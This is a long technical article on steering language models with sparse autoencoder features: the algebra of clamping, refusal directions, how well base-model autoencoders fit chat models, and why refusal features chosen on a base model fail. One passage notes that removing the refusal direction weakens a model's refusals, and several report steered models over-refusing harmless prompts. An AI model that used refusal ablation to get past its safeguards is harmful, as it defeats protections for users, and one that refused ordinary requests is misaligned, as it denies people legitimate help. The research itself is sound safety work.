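# Steering language models with sparse autoencoder features: transfer between models and the cost to capability

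## How sparse autoencoder steering works

Sparse autoencoder steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining it or rewriting its prompt. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits the model's internal activity into thousands or millions of features. Many of these respond to something a person can recognise, such as a landmark, a bug in a program or the wording of a refusal. To steer the model, an engineer picks a feature and raises or lowers its activation. The technique grew out of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, and safety researchers adopted it because raising certain features makes a model refuse harmful requests. Its usefulness for safety depends on whether a feature found on one model works on another, and on how much steering damages the model's other abilities.

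### Activations, base models and chat models

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output back, and after the last layer the model uses the vector to predict the next token. The vector's entries at a given layer and token are the model's activations there. According to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team's release of sparse autoencoders for its own models, the vector has 2,048 entries in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 4,096 in the larger Qwen3-8B. In the rest of this section, x is the vector at one layer and one token.

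Developers usually train a model in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The second produces an instruction-tuned model, also called a chat model, which follows instructions and declines some requests. The two models have the same architecture and vector width, but the second stage changes the weights, so the same sentence produces somewhat different activations in each model.

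### What the autoencoder computes

A single entry of x rarely means anything on its own. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns x into a much longer vector z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation of x:

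z = σ(Ex + a)

x̂ = b + Dz = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Here E and D are learned matrices, a and b are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most entries of z to zero. The activation of feature i is zᵢ. Column i of D, written dᵢ, is the feature's decoder vector, the direction that the feature contributes to the residual stream when it is active. The sum x̂ is the reconstruction.

SAE training balances accurate reconstruction against sparsity. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) minimised the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations, to keep the code sparse. Other designs get sparsity from σ itself. A Top-k SAE, the kind used in *Qwen-Scope*, keeps only the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. For Qwen3-1.7B, this leaves 50 or 100 active features out of about 32,000.

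The reconstruction x̂ never matches the activation x perfectly, and the difference, e = x − x̂, is the error term. The average squared size of e, as a share of the total variance of the activations, is the unexplained variance. It can be large. The three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% was unexplained.

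### Three edits, and the identity behind them

Clamping sets the feature's activation to a fixed number c, the clamp value. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a function that replaces entry i of z with c and copies every other entry. The decoder then turns the edited code back into a vector for the next layer. In that paper, clamping made Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more unsafe prompts but also lowered the model's other scores.

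The addition method adds a multiple of the decoder vector dᵢ directly to the residual stream, x′ = x + αdᵢ, without using the autoencoder's sparse code. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative α suppresses it.

Removal takes out whatever the feature is contributing at the moment. It is a clamp with c = 0.

These look like different operations, and papers often present them as such, but a few lines of algebra bring them together. Clamping changes exactly one term in the decoder's sum: zᵢdᵢ becomes cdᵢ. The new reconstruction is therefore

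x̂′ = x̂ + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

Adding the old error term back gives

x′ = x̂′ + e = x̂ + e + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ = x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

The other features, the offset b and the error cancel, leaving the original vector plus a multiple of one decoder vector. This holds for every SAE whose decoder is a weighted sum plus an offset, whatever function σ the encoder uses.

In a simple example, the residual stream has only two dimensions, the decoder vector dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, and the clamp value is 10. The feature is off at one token and already on at another, where its activation is 4.

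| | Feature off | Feature on |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector x | (2, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Feature activation zᵢ | 0 | 4 |
| Reconstruction x̂ | (1.5, 1.2) | (4.4, 3.5) |
| Error term e | (0.5, −0.2) | (0.6, −0.5) |
| Push (10 − zᵢ)dᵢ | (6, 8) | (3.6, 4.8) |
| Reconstruction after the clamp | (7.5, 9.2) | (8.0, 8.3) |
| Steered vector x′ | (8, 9) | (8.6, 7.8) |

In both columns, the last row is the first row plus the push. When the feature is off, clamping it to 10 is the same as adding 10dᵢ. When it is on, clamping adds only enough to bring it up to 10, while adding 10dᵢ would move the vector further, to (11, 11). Removing the feature changes nothing in the first column and moves the vector in the second to (2.6, −0.2).

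Clamping can also weaken the behaviour it was meant to strengthen if the feature's activation is already above the target. For example, clamping a feature from 12 to 10 adds −2dᵢ. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, tested a variant that clamps only when the activation is below the target. The variant's overall steering score was almost the same as the ordinary clamp's, so this problem probably matters little in practice.

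### The autoencoder supplies the direction

Any one feature is inactive on most tokens, so on those tokens a clamp adds the constant vector cdᵢ. The direction comes from the SAE, and adding it is the same vector addition used in dense steering, where researchers compute a direction from activations without an SAE.

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) shift a set of features by fixed amounts and show that these shifts reduce to a single vector that can be computed in advance. On four models, using this vector matched the full encode-and-decode route to within rounding error, and the full route took 13 to 29 times as long per token. A true clamp can't be reduced to a precomputed vector, because the change it makes depends on zᵢ, which the encoder has to compute for each token.

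*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses SAEs only as dictionaries. It takes the decoder vectors of features that are active across a batch of examples, then tests each one as a steering vector under the same protocol as vectors from other methods. It avoids passing the edit through the decoder because, according to the paper, doing so could introduce reconstruction error.

That worry applies only if the engineer discards the error term, which O'Brien and colleagues' definition treats as optional. Without e, the model in the example above would continue from (7.5, 9.2) instead of (8, 9), and it would run on the imperfect x̂ at every token even without steering. With e kept, clamping a feature to the value it already has leaves the model unchanged, so any harm from steering comes from the direction, size and location of the push. Two experiments with the same clamp value are therefore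 hard to compare if only one of them kept the error term.

Steering strengths are also hard to compare because papers measure them in different units. Templeton and colleagues use multiples of the highest activation a feature reached on the SAE's training data, so a strength of 10 means ten times that maximum. O'Brien and colleagues give raw activation values, so a strength of 10 means an activation of 10. Others scale a vector of length 1, so the multiplier needed depends on how large the model's activations are. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, needed a multiplier of 100 on Google's Gemma 2 9B but only 2.5 on Meta's Llama 3 8B. Papers also differ on what zero means. Clamping a feature to zero switches it off, but *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) defines its coefficient so that zero leaves the model unchanged.

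### The refusal direction

The standard dense alternative for refusal is the refusal direction. Researchers run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through a chat model, record the activations at a fixed layer and token, and subtract one average from the other:

r = mean(x on harmful requests) − mean(x on harmless requests)

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes a refusal direction using a method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. It records the model's activations at the last prompt token for 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests, subtracts the harmless average from the harmful average, and scales the result to length 1. Removing this direction from the activations weakens refusal, and adding it makes a model refuse even harmless requests.

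Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for eleven groups of prompts, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same tradeoff, with the model refusing more harmful prompts but also more benign ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more context.

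Since r and the decoder vectors are in the same space, an SAE can help decompose r into features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) did this for Qwen3-1.7B and found that r combined several features related to the register of a refusal. Only one of them produced the opening token that carried the causal effect. In larger models, Joad and colleagues found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to particular styles or subjects.

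The difference between the average activations on two sets of requests reflects everything that separates the sets, including their topics and phrasing. The main argument for using an SAE is that if it can isolate the part that produces refusal, steering with that part alone should disturb other behaviours less. Assogba and colleagues argue similarly that concepts overlap in the dense activations, so an intervention aimed at one behaviour will disturb others. The argument assumes that the SAE's features separate concepts better than the difference in averages does, and that a feature that is active during refusals also causes them.

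### What the experiments measure

Researchers judge refusal steering by how often the model refuses unsafe prompts, which should rise, and how often it refuses safe ones, which should stay low. Refusing a safe prompt is called over-refusal.

Two prompt sets, WildGuard and XSTest, appear repeatedly. WildGuard contains synthetic prompts labeled safe or unsafe, and many of the unsafe ones hide the request inside a role-play or hypothetical scenario. XSTest has plainer prompts and tests for over-refusal. It includes safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", as well as openly unsafe questions. O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier from WildGuard's makers to identify refusals on WildGuard and GPT-4o to identify them on XSTest, so refusal rates on the two sets are not strictly comparable.

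Four further tests track abilities that have nothing obvious to do with safety:

- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions across dozens of school, university and professional subjects. There are four options, so guessing scores about 25%.
- GSM8K sets grade-school word problems in arithmetic. In one of them a girl has 15 light blue, 45 dark blue, 40 light green and 50 dark green spools of thread, and the model must work out what percentage are blue (40%).
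- TruthfulQA asks questions to which many people would give a popular but false answer.
- IFEval checks whether the model obeys explicit instructions about its output, such as a minimum length.

The capability cost of steering is the drop in these scores when steering is on. A model loses the mark on a maths problem whether it refuses to answer or answers wrongly, so finding the cause of a drop requires reading the transcripts.

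### From the Golden Gate Bridge to bias tests

Researchers were steering models by adding vectors to activations before SAE steering existed, and earlier work had found interpretable SAE features in small models. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied SAE steering to Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They trained SAEs on the model's middle layer and clamped features at every token. When they clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for code errors to three times its maximum made the model report an error in a program that had none. Clamping the same feature to minus five times its maximum made the model overlook a real bug and give the output that correct code would have produced.

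Interesting effects usually required setting a feature to values outside its natural range. Templeton and colleagues suspected this was because they changed one feature at a time, whereas several related features would rise together in ordinary text. At around a hundred times a feature's natural maximum, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

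They also made a rough comparison with dense steering. For each of seven examples, they built a dense vector from the one or two pieces of text that had been enough to find the feature. The dense vector did as well as the feature in two cases and failed to steer usefully in five. But they had picked the seven because feature steering worked on them, and they judged the results by eye. They said that with more examples the dense vectors might do as well or better. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* later confirmed that the basic mechanics of feature steering work, with results that varied by feature, layer and strength.

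Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) quantitatively tested steering in Claude 3 Sonnet, using 29 features related to social bias and political ideology and steering factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on MMLU held up fairly well between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the same range worked for all 29 features. A second test, of biomedical questions, gave similar results.

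Within the tolerable range, the features still had effects that their labels did not predict. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion shifted answers about immigration by 21.6%, while the immigration feature shifted them by 3.9%. However, a feature for neutrality and another for weighing multiple perspectives lowered bias scores across nine categories with little loss of accuracy.

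Durmus and colleagues attributed the unexpected effects to having chosen features by the text that activates them, which doesn't necessarily match what the features do when amplified. The study was limited because it relied on multiple-choice tests with only ten sampled answers per question, and it applied steering to the user's text as well as the model's reply. Still, it showed early on that steering at a strength that keeps MMLU scores steady can have unintended effects on other behavior.

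### Three meanings of transfer

In both Anthropic studies, the researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet, which was already fine-tuned, with an SAE trained on that same model, so the question of transfer didn't arise. People who work with open models often don't have an SAE trained on the model they want to steer. Of the seven models in *Qwen-Scope*, six are base models and one is instruction-tuned, so anyone who wants to steer the chat version of one of those six must reuse an SAE trained on another model or train a new one. When people ask whether SAE steering "transfers", they may mean any of three things.

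An SAE trained on a base model's activations may reconstruct the chat model's less accurately, and unexplained variance measures how much the reconstruction misses. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* used an SAE from the base version of Qwen3-1.7B to study an instruction-tuned model, and checked its reconstruction before relying on the features. If the engineer keeps the error term when steering, a poor reconstruction does not itself damage the model. But it makes the feature activation zᵢ less reliable, which affects both the choice of features and how far a clamp shifts the activations.

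Another question is whether features chosen on one model can steer another. An engineer runs prompts through the base model, notes which features become active, and then steers the chat model along their decoder vectors. This can still fail even if the SAE fits both models perfectly, because the effect of steering depends on later layers, which instruction tuning has changed. Instruction tuning has also changed which features are active on a harmful request. Work on social bias gives some reason to expect such failures. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering suppressed stereotyped answers in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models.

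Using a feature from one model to steer another requires translating its direction if the models' activation spaces differ. A decoder vector dᵢ from Qwen3-1.7B has 2,048 entries, so it cannot be added to the 4,096-entry residual stream of Qwen3-8B. It can be added to the residual stream of Qwen3.5-2B, which also has 2,048 entries, but there is no reason to expect the same coordinates to have the same meaning in two separately trained models. The engineer therefore needs to learn a map T from both models' activations on the same text and steer the second model with Tdᵢ, so success depends on the map as well as the feature.

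## Choosing the autoencoder: does one trained on the base model fit the chat model?

Whether a base-model SAE will do for a chat model depends first on how well it describes the chat model's activations.

### Why engineers reuse base-model autoencoders

Few groups could train a full suite of SAEs every time someone fine-tunes a model, because it takes so much compute and storage. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and a few layers of a third. The work took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 20 pebibytes of disk to store activations.

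Steering often needs an SAE for only one layer, though, which takes far less compute to train. At the batch size and speed that Lieberum and colleagues report, training an SAE with 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens would take about a day on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. This estimate excludes the compute needed to run the language model and collect its activations, which take up about 100 tebibytes for a single layer of Gemma 2 9B. Reusing existing SAEs therefore saves the most for someone who doesn't yet know which layer to steer.

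Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on base models and added a few for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B as a comparison. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on the base Llama 3.1 8B. Two newer suites cover chat models. The download page for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists SAEs for both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

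| Suite | Models | Weights used in training | Text used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Base, plus three layers of the instruction-tuned 9B | Pretraining text |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Base | SlimPajama, a public pretraining dataset |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Base and instruction-tuned | Google's own data |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Base, except for the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen's own pretraining data |
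| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3 1.7B and 4B; layers 0–8 of Qwen3 8B | Instruction-tuned | FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages |

### Two ways to measure fit

Unexplained variance is the more direct measure, but papers calculate it differently. Lieberum and colleagues divide the SAE's average squared error by the error from always guessing the average activation. He, Shu and colleagues divide by the average squared length of the activations, without subtracting the average activation first. Their formula gives a lower unexplained share when the activations have a large component in common. Suppose the average squared length is 100, the common component accounts for 60 of that, and the SAE's average squared error is 20. The unexplained share is 20/(100 − 60), or 50%, by the first formula and 20/100, or 20%, by the second.

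The other measure is splice loss. Researchers replace the activation x with the reconstruction x̂ at one layer, run the remaining layers, and record how much worse the model predicts the next token. Prediction loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, so a rise of 0.1 means that this probability typically falls by about 10%. Splice loss shows how much of the information that later layers rely on is in the features, but it doesn't predict the damage from steering when the engineer keeps the error term.

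The two measures can disagree because unexplained variance counts an error by its size, even if the later layers don't use that part of the vector, while splice loss counts only errors that change the predictions.

### Early tests: good transfer, with exceptions

In July 2024, interpretability researchers published an early test of whether SAEs transfer from base to chat models. For each pair of models, they trained one SAE on the base version and another on the chat version, at the same middle layer and on the same general text, and then swapped them. The swap made very little difference on Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B. Mistral-7B-Instruct had nearly the same loss with the base SAE spliced in as with its own, although the base SAE used more active features. Both SAEs reconstructed replies to instructions less well than general text, but the base SAE still did about as well as the chat SAE.

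The researchers excluded from most of these tests the tokens whose activations were unusually long vectors, which made up fewer than 1% of activations. The SAEs could not reconstruct these vectors in the model they weren't trained on, and the errors spread through the rest of the computation. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, about half of these tokens were the marker that begins a text, and nearly all the others were newlines.

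Fine-tuning the base SAE on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations fixed the problem. The fine-tuned SAE reconstructed Mistral-7B-Instruct's activations about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, with no tokens excluded, and it used fewer active features. The researchers did not check whether those features were still as easy to interpret.

Transfer failed altogether on Gemma v1 2B, where the differences between the base and chat weights are unusually large. A second group then tested models with more specialised fine-tuning, using versions of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics and Gemma v1 2B trained on Python code. The Python model started from the chat version of Gemma, so it was two rounds of training away from the base model.

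| | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma v1 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two models' activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Splice loss, base model | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Splice loss, fine-tuned model | 0.16 | 4.21 |
| Explained variance, base model | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Explained variance, fine-tuned model | 0.58 | −10.27 |
| Average correlation of a feature's activations across the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

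A negative explained variance means the SAE did worse than guessing the average, so it was useless as a description of the Python model's activations. About 10% of the features still had activations that correlated above 0.8 with those in the base model, though the researchers thought this might be noise. In the Mistral pair, unexplained variance rose from 32% to 42%, while the splice loss hardly changed. All these measurements used the SAE's original training text. The results might have been worse on mathematics problems and code, which these models were fine-tuned for.

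The similarity of the activations was a warning sign in both cases, and it takes only a few minutes to compute. Two models are too few to set a threshold, but an engineer who finds a value like 0.67 should expect the base model's autoencoder to fit the chat model poorly.

### Larger models and the last layer

Later chat models have behaved more like Mistral than like Gemma v1. He, Shu and colleagues ran about 4,000 chat histories through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no significant deterioration in their base-model SAEs, except at the last layer. At layer 15, splicing in the reconstruction raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model and by only 0.090 in the chat model. The SAE is unlikely to fit the chat model better than the model it was trained on, and He, Shu and colleagues suggest that the chat task is less sensitive to reconstruction errors. Any low splice loss on chat text may therefore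 reflect the task rather than a good fit.

Lieberum and colleagues had a better comparison, since they had also trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. On 1,024 replies written by that model, the base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the chat SAEs did, but they compared less well on unexplained variance. They speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes the weight given to existing features, and also adds some chat-specific ones that have little influence on the next token. An SAE that lacked the new features would then look worse on variance than on loss. If so, a base SAE may lack features needed to steer refusal, because refusal is the kind of behaviour that chat training adds.

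*DLM-Scope* (2026) also found an exception at the last layer it tested. It applied base SAEs to the instruction-tuned version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model. Such models fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The SAEs transferred well at five of the six depths tested and poorly at the deepest. This is a good reason to steer at an earlier layer when reusing a base SAE.

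### Chat text, chat weights and feature drift

A base SAE can fit a chat model poorly because the text or the weights differ. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Feature Drift*. They trained Top-k SAEs on the base versions of six models (two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families) at roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of the model's depth. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time, and was trained on 2 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text.

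Switching the base model's input from pretraining text to chat conversations raised unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base model to the chat model on those conversations added another 2 to 3%, so most of the loss came from the change in text. The base SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on the chat models with chat text. The gap might be larger with equal training, since the chat SAEs were trained on only a quarter as many tokens.

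The Qwen2.5 models lost almost nothing at either step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data, which would expose the models to chat text before instruction tuning. If they are right, transfer should be easier whenever pretraining data includes conversations, but they did not test this directly.

The usual explanation for why a base SAE works on a chat model, that the two models' activations are nearly the same, doesn't fully explain it. Galichin and colleagues ran identical text through both models and found that the cosine similarity between their activations fell below 0.9 on 13 to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. They propose feature drift as an alternative, in which fine-tuning keeps the existing features but changes when and how strongly they activate. They tested this on the divergent tokens with two ratios.

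The explained ratio compares the SAE's error with the distance between the two models:

ER = MSE(x_chat, SAE(x_chat)) / MSE(x_chat, x_base)

Here MSE is the mean squared error, and x_chat and x_base are the activations of the chat and base models on the same token. A ratio below 1 means the SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the features must describe some of what changed. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

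The intersection ratio looks at which features are active in each model:

IR = (features active in both models) / (features active in either model)

The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model has 100 active features, that means they share between about 18 and 67. So on these tokens, the two models activate substantially different sets of features from the same dictionary.

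The two ratios support feature drift but don't rule out new features. At an explained ratio of 0.7, the SAE's error is still 70% as large as the gap between the models, and that error could include many directions that the base SAE never learned. The test is also lenient because it keeps only the tokens where the gap is large. A small change in input can make a Top-k SAE swap many of its weaker features, so some of the low overlap may come from the SAE and not from fine-tuning. A useful control would be to add random noise the same size as the gap to the base activations and count how many features change.

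### The case for training on the chat model

If the SAE's training text accounts for most of the mismatch, changing that text might improve the fit more than changing the model it is trained on. Galichin and colleagues cite earlier work in which base-model SAEs trained on chat-focused data could approximate the refusal direction.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, studied how to prepare that text. SAE training normally joins documents end to end and cuts the result into blocks of equal length, so the model processes a conversation with unrelated text in front of it. Li and colleagues' method, FAST, instead runs each conversation through the chat model separately, in the format used to fine-tune the model. They compared it with block training on pretraining text and with block training on the same conversations.

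The largest gains were on special tokens, the markers that open and close each turn of a conversation. The reconstruction errors below are for a standard SAE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They are on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so each increase of 1 doubles the error.

| Training method | Error on special tokens (log₂) | Error relative to FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of pretraining text | 5.20 | About 23 times |
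| Blocks of conversations | 1.51 | About 1.8 times |
| FAST | 0.65 | 1 |

Most of the improvement came from training on conversations, and keeping each conversation separate helped further. The differences could be much smaller on ordinary tokens. For one Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct SAE, training with FAST gave an overall error about 16% lower than training on blocks of pretraining text, but only about 2% lower than training on blocks of conversations.

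Special tokens are few, but they matter for refusal because researchers usually take the refusal direction from the last token before the reply, which is part of the chat template. In Gemma 2 that token is a newline, and newlines were among the tokens that the base SAEs failed to reconstruct in Mistral. An SAE with a good overall score could therefore be least accurate at the token where the engineer looks for refusal features.

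FAST leaves open whether base-model SAEs are good enough. Li and colleagues trained all three kinds of SAE on the chat models, so their experiment compares training text and formatting, not base weights with chat weights. They also used only about 41 million tokens per SAE, while the public suites used billions, and longer training might narrow the gaps.

The public chat-model SAEs don't follow this recipe either. *Qwen-Scope* includes one instruction-tuned model, whose SAEs were trained on pretraining data. He, Wang and colleagues used chat weights but trained on plain educational web pages, and tested reconstruction on the same kind of text. Lieberum and colleagues came closer by wrapping pretraining documents in Gemma's chat format. By Galichin and colleagues' figures, switching to chat weights alone would address the smaller part of the mismatch.

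For Qwen3-1.7B, an engineer can in principle choose between a base SAE from *Qwen-Scope* and a chat SAE from He, Wang and colleagues, who used theirs to steer refusal. Their paper compares the designs of the two suites but not how well they reconstruct the same activations. For Qwen3-8B, their chat SAEs cover only the first nine of 36 layers, so only base SAEs are available for the middle layers.

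### Loading errors that look like failed transfer

An SAE may score poorly on the chat model because of a setup error rather than fine-tuning. It works only if the engineer takes activations from the same point in the network, scales them the same way, and applies the same activation function as the SAE's developers did.

The Llama Scope SAEs can need extra setup to work correctly. During training, He, Shu and colleagues rescaled the activations to an average length of √d, where d is the number of entries in the vector (for Llama 3.1 8B, √4096 = 64). After training, they replaced the Top-k rule with a fixed threshold, so that each feature switches on or off independently of the others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, found that their version of the SAE software applied neither the rescaling nor the threshold automatically. They had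 to add both themselves, using a threshold of 0.3555 and excluding the first token from the average length because its activation is abnormally long. Skipping any of these steps produced degenerate feature activations.

The encoder computes Ex + a and then applies a threshold. If the activation x is on the wrong scale, Ex is out of proportion to the offset a, and the wrong features pass the threshold. If the threshold is missing, many weak features that should be zero stay active. In either case, the SAE would fail on the base model too.

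Testing an SAE at the wrong layer can also make the fit look better than it is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports an early check in which a Qwen-Scope base SAE seemed to explain 82% of the variance in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B. The check used activations from block 23, but the SAE was meant for activations after block 27, the model's last. There it explained only 50%. The paper gives no matching figure for the base model, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall came from instruction tuning and how much from the layer being hard to reconstruct in either model.

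The simplest safeguard is to run the SAE on its original base model with ordinary text first, and to move to the chat model only after reproducing the published scores. Extreme activations need separate treatment because the Qwen Team filtered them out when training *Qwen-Scope*. They were most common at the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, so a test that includes that token may fail for reasons that have little to do with the rest of the prompt.

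### Good averages and rare features

Even a correctly loaded SAE with excellent scores may lack the feature the engineer needs. Suppose a refusal component appears on one token in 1,000 and accounts for 5% of the variance there. An SAE that missed it would lose only 0.005% of the total variance, far too little to notice beside the differences Galichin and colleagues measured. Models also refuse so rarely in general text and everyday conversation that errors about refusal barely affect the average splice loss.

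Testing on harmful requests helps, but it still measures how well the SAE reconstructs the whole activation rather than the part that causes refusal. In their refusal case study, Galichin and colleagues could only partly reconstruct the refusal direction from a base SAE's features, even though such SAEs had reconstructed chat activations well on average.

A mediocre reconstruction score doesn't rule an SAE out, either. The Qwen3-1.7B SAE that explained only half the variance supplied features that changed the model's behaviour in all 30 cases tested. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* treats this result, rather than the reconstruction score, as the decisive evidence that the features were usable.

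## Choosing the features: why those picked on the base model can fail

Once an engineer has a base-model SAE that fits the chat model, they must choose which of its tens of thousands of features to raise. The usual method is to rank the features by how strongly they activate on harmful requests, in either the base model or the chat model. In an experiment that compared the two rankings, raising the features picked on the chat model made it refuse, while raising those picked on the base model had almost no effect.

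Much of the confusion about whether SAE steering transfers comes from conflating two kinds of reuse. The first is reusing the dictionary, which means running the base-trained SAE on the chat model and choosing features there. The second also reuses the selection, by keeping the features chosen on the base model. Several studies have successfully reused a dictionary. The only direct evidence on reusing a selection for refusal is one case in which it failed.

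### One dictionary, two rankings

Galichin and colleagues ran this experiment on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using their base-model SAE for layer 15 throughout.

They first computed the chat model's refusal direction r at the last token before the reply, using harmful requests from four public collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

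Next, they scored every feature by how much more active it was on the harmful requests:

sᵢ = mean(zᵢ on harmful requests) − mean(zᵢ on harmless requests)

They did this once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's, then kept the top k features from each ranking, with k from 1 to 64.

A feature can be very active on harmful requests without pointing towards refusal. To see how much of r the chosen features could rebuild, Galichin and colleagues looked for the weighted sum of their decoder vectors that came closest to it, allowing no negative weights:

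rₖ = Σ wᵢdᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0, chosen to minimise ‖r − rₖ‖²

The cosine similarity between rₖ and r measures how well this worked.

| Features kept | Picked on the base model | Picked on the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

The best fit leaves an error perpendicular to rₖ, so the features recover a share of r's squared length equal to the squared cosine between r and rₖ. At 64 features, that share is 26% for the chat-picked list and 12% for the base-picked list. The two lists had only 5 features in common. Two random lists of 64 from the SAE's 65,536 features would share about 0.06 on average, so the rankings are related, but the lists are not interchangeable.

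Finally, Galichin and colleagues steered the chat model by adding rₖ to its residual stream at layer 15, at every token, while it answered 100 harmless Alpaca prompts. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". The model refused about half the prompts with 64 features picked on the chat model, but fewer than 5% with features picked on the base model, however many they used. On 100 prompts, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, so chance can't account for the gap.

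The features picked on the base model failed even though their weights were fitted to the chat model's refusal direction, which someone working only on the base model would not have.

### Where the failure comes from

Both rankings drew on the same SAE dictionary, which contained the features that worked, but the base ranking missed them. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to feature drift, in which instruction tuning changes when those features activate.

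That reading is plausible, but the two models also received different inputs. The chat model received each request in its chat template, and the researchers recorded activations at the newline that ends the template. The base model received only the request and a newline, and they recorded activations at that newline. In the template, the newline follows a marker that opens the model's turn, so the next token should begin an assistant's reply. After a bare newline, a base model might just as well continue with a second paragraph of the request or a list of similar requests. Features involved in starting a refusal are therefore less likely to be active there, regardless of what instruction tuning changed.

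Base models do refuse, and how often depends heavily on the prompt's format. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a September 2024 post, reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while chat models refused 90% and 3%. A steering vector taken from a chat model's activations could also make a base model refuse. The post reports LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, as a contrary case. In the comments, a co-author reports that Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on public text, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the user's and assistant's turns. It refused 100% when the prompt also described a helpful, polite assistant, though many of those refusals were inept.

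A lower refusal rate is enough by itself to change the ranking. Suppose one feature has an activation of 10 whenever the model is about to refuse, and another has an activation of 6 on every harmful request, whether or not the model refuses it. Both are at zero otherwise. With the refusal rates from the post, the scores would be:

| | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal feature | 0.90 × 10 − 0.03 × 10 = 8.7 | 0.48 × 10 − 0.03 × 10 = 4.5 |
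| Harmful-topic feature | 6 | 6 |

The refusal feature ranks first in the chat model and second in the base model, although it has the same function in both. With thousands of features that respond to violence, drugs or crime, the refusal feature could easily drop out of the top 64. An engineer could partly correct for this by ranking features only on the harmful requests that the base model refused.

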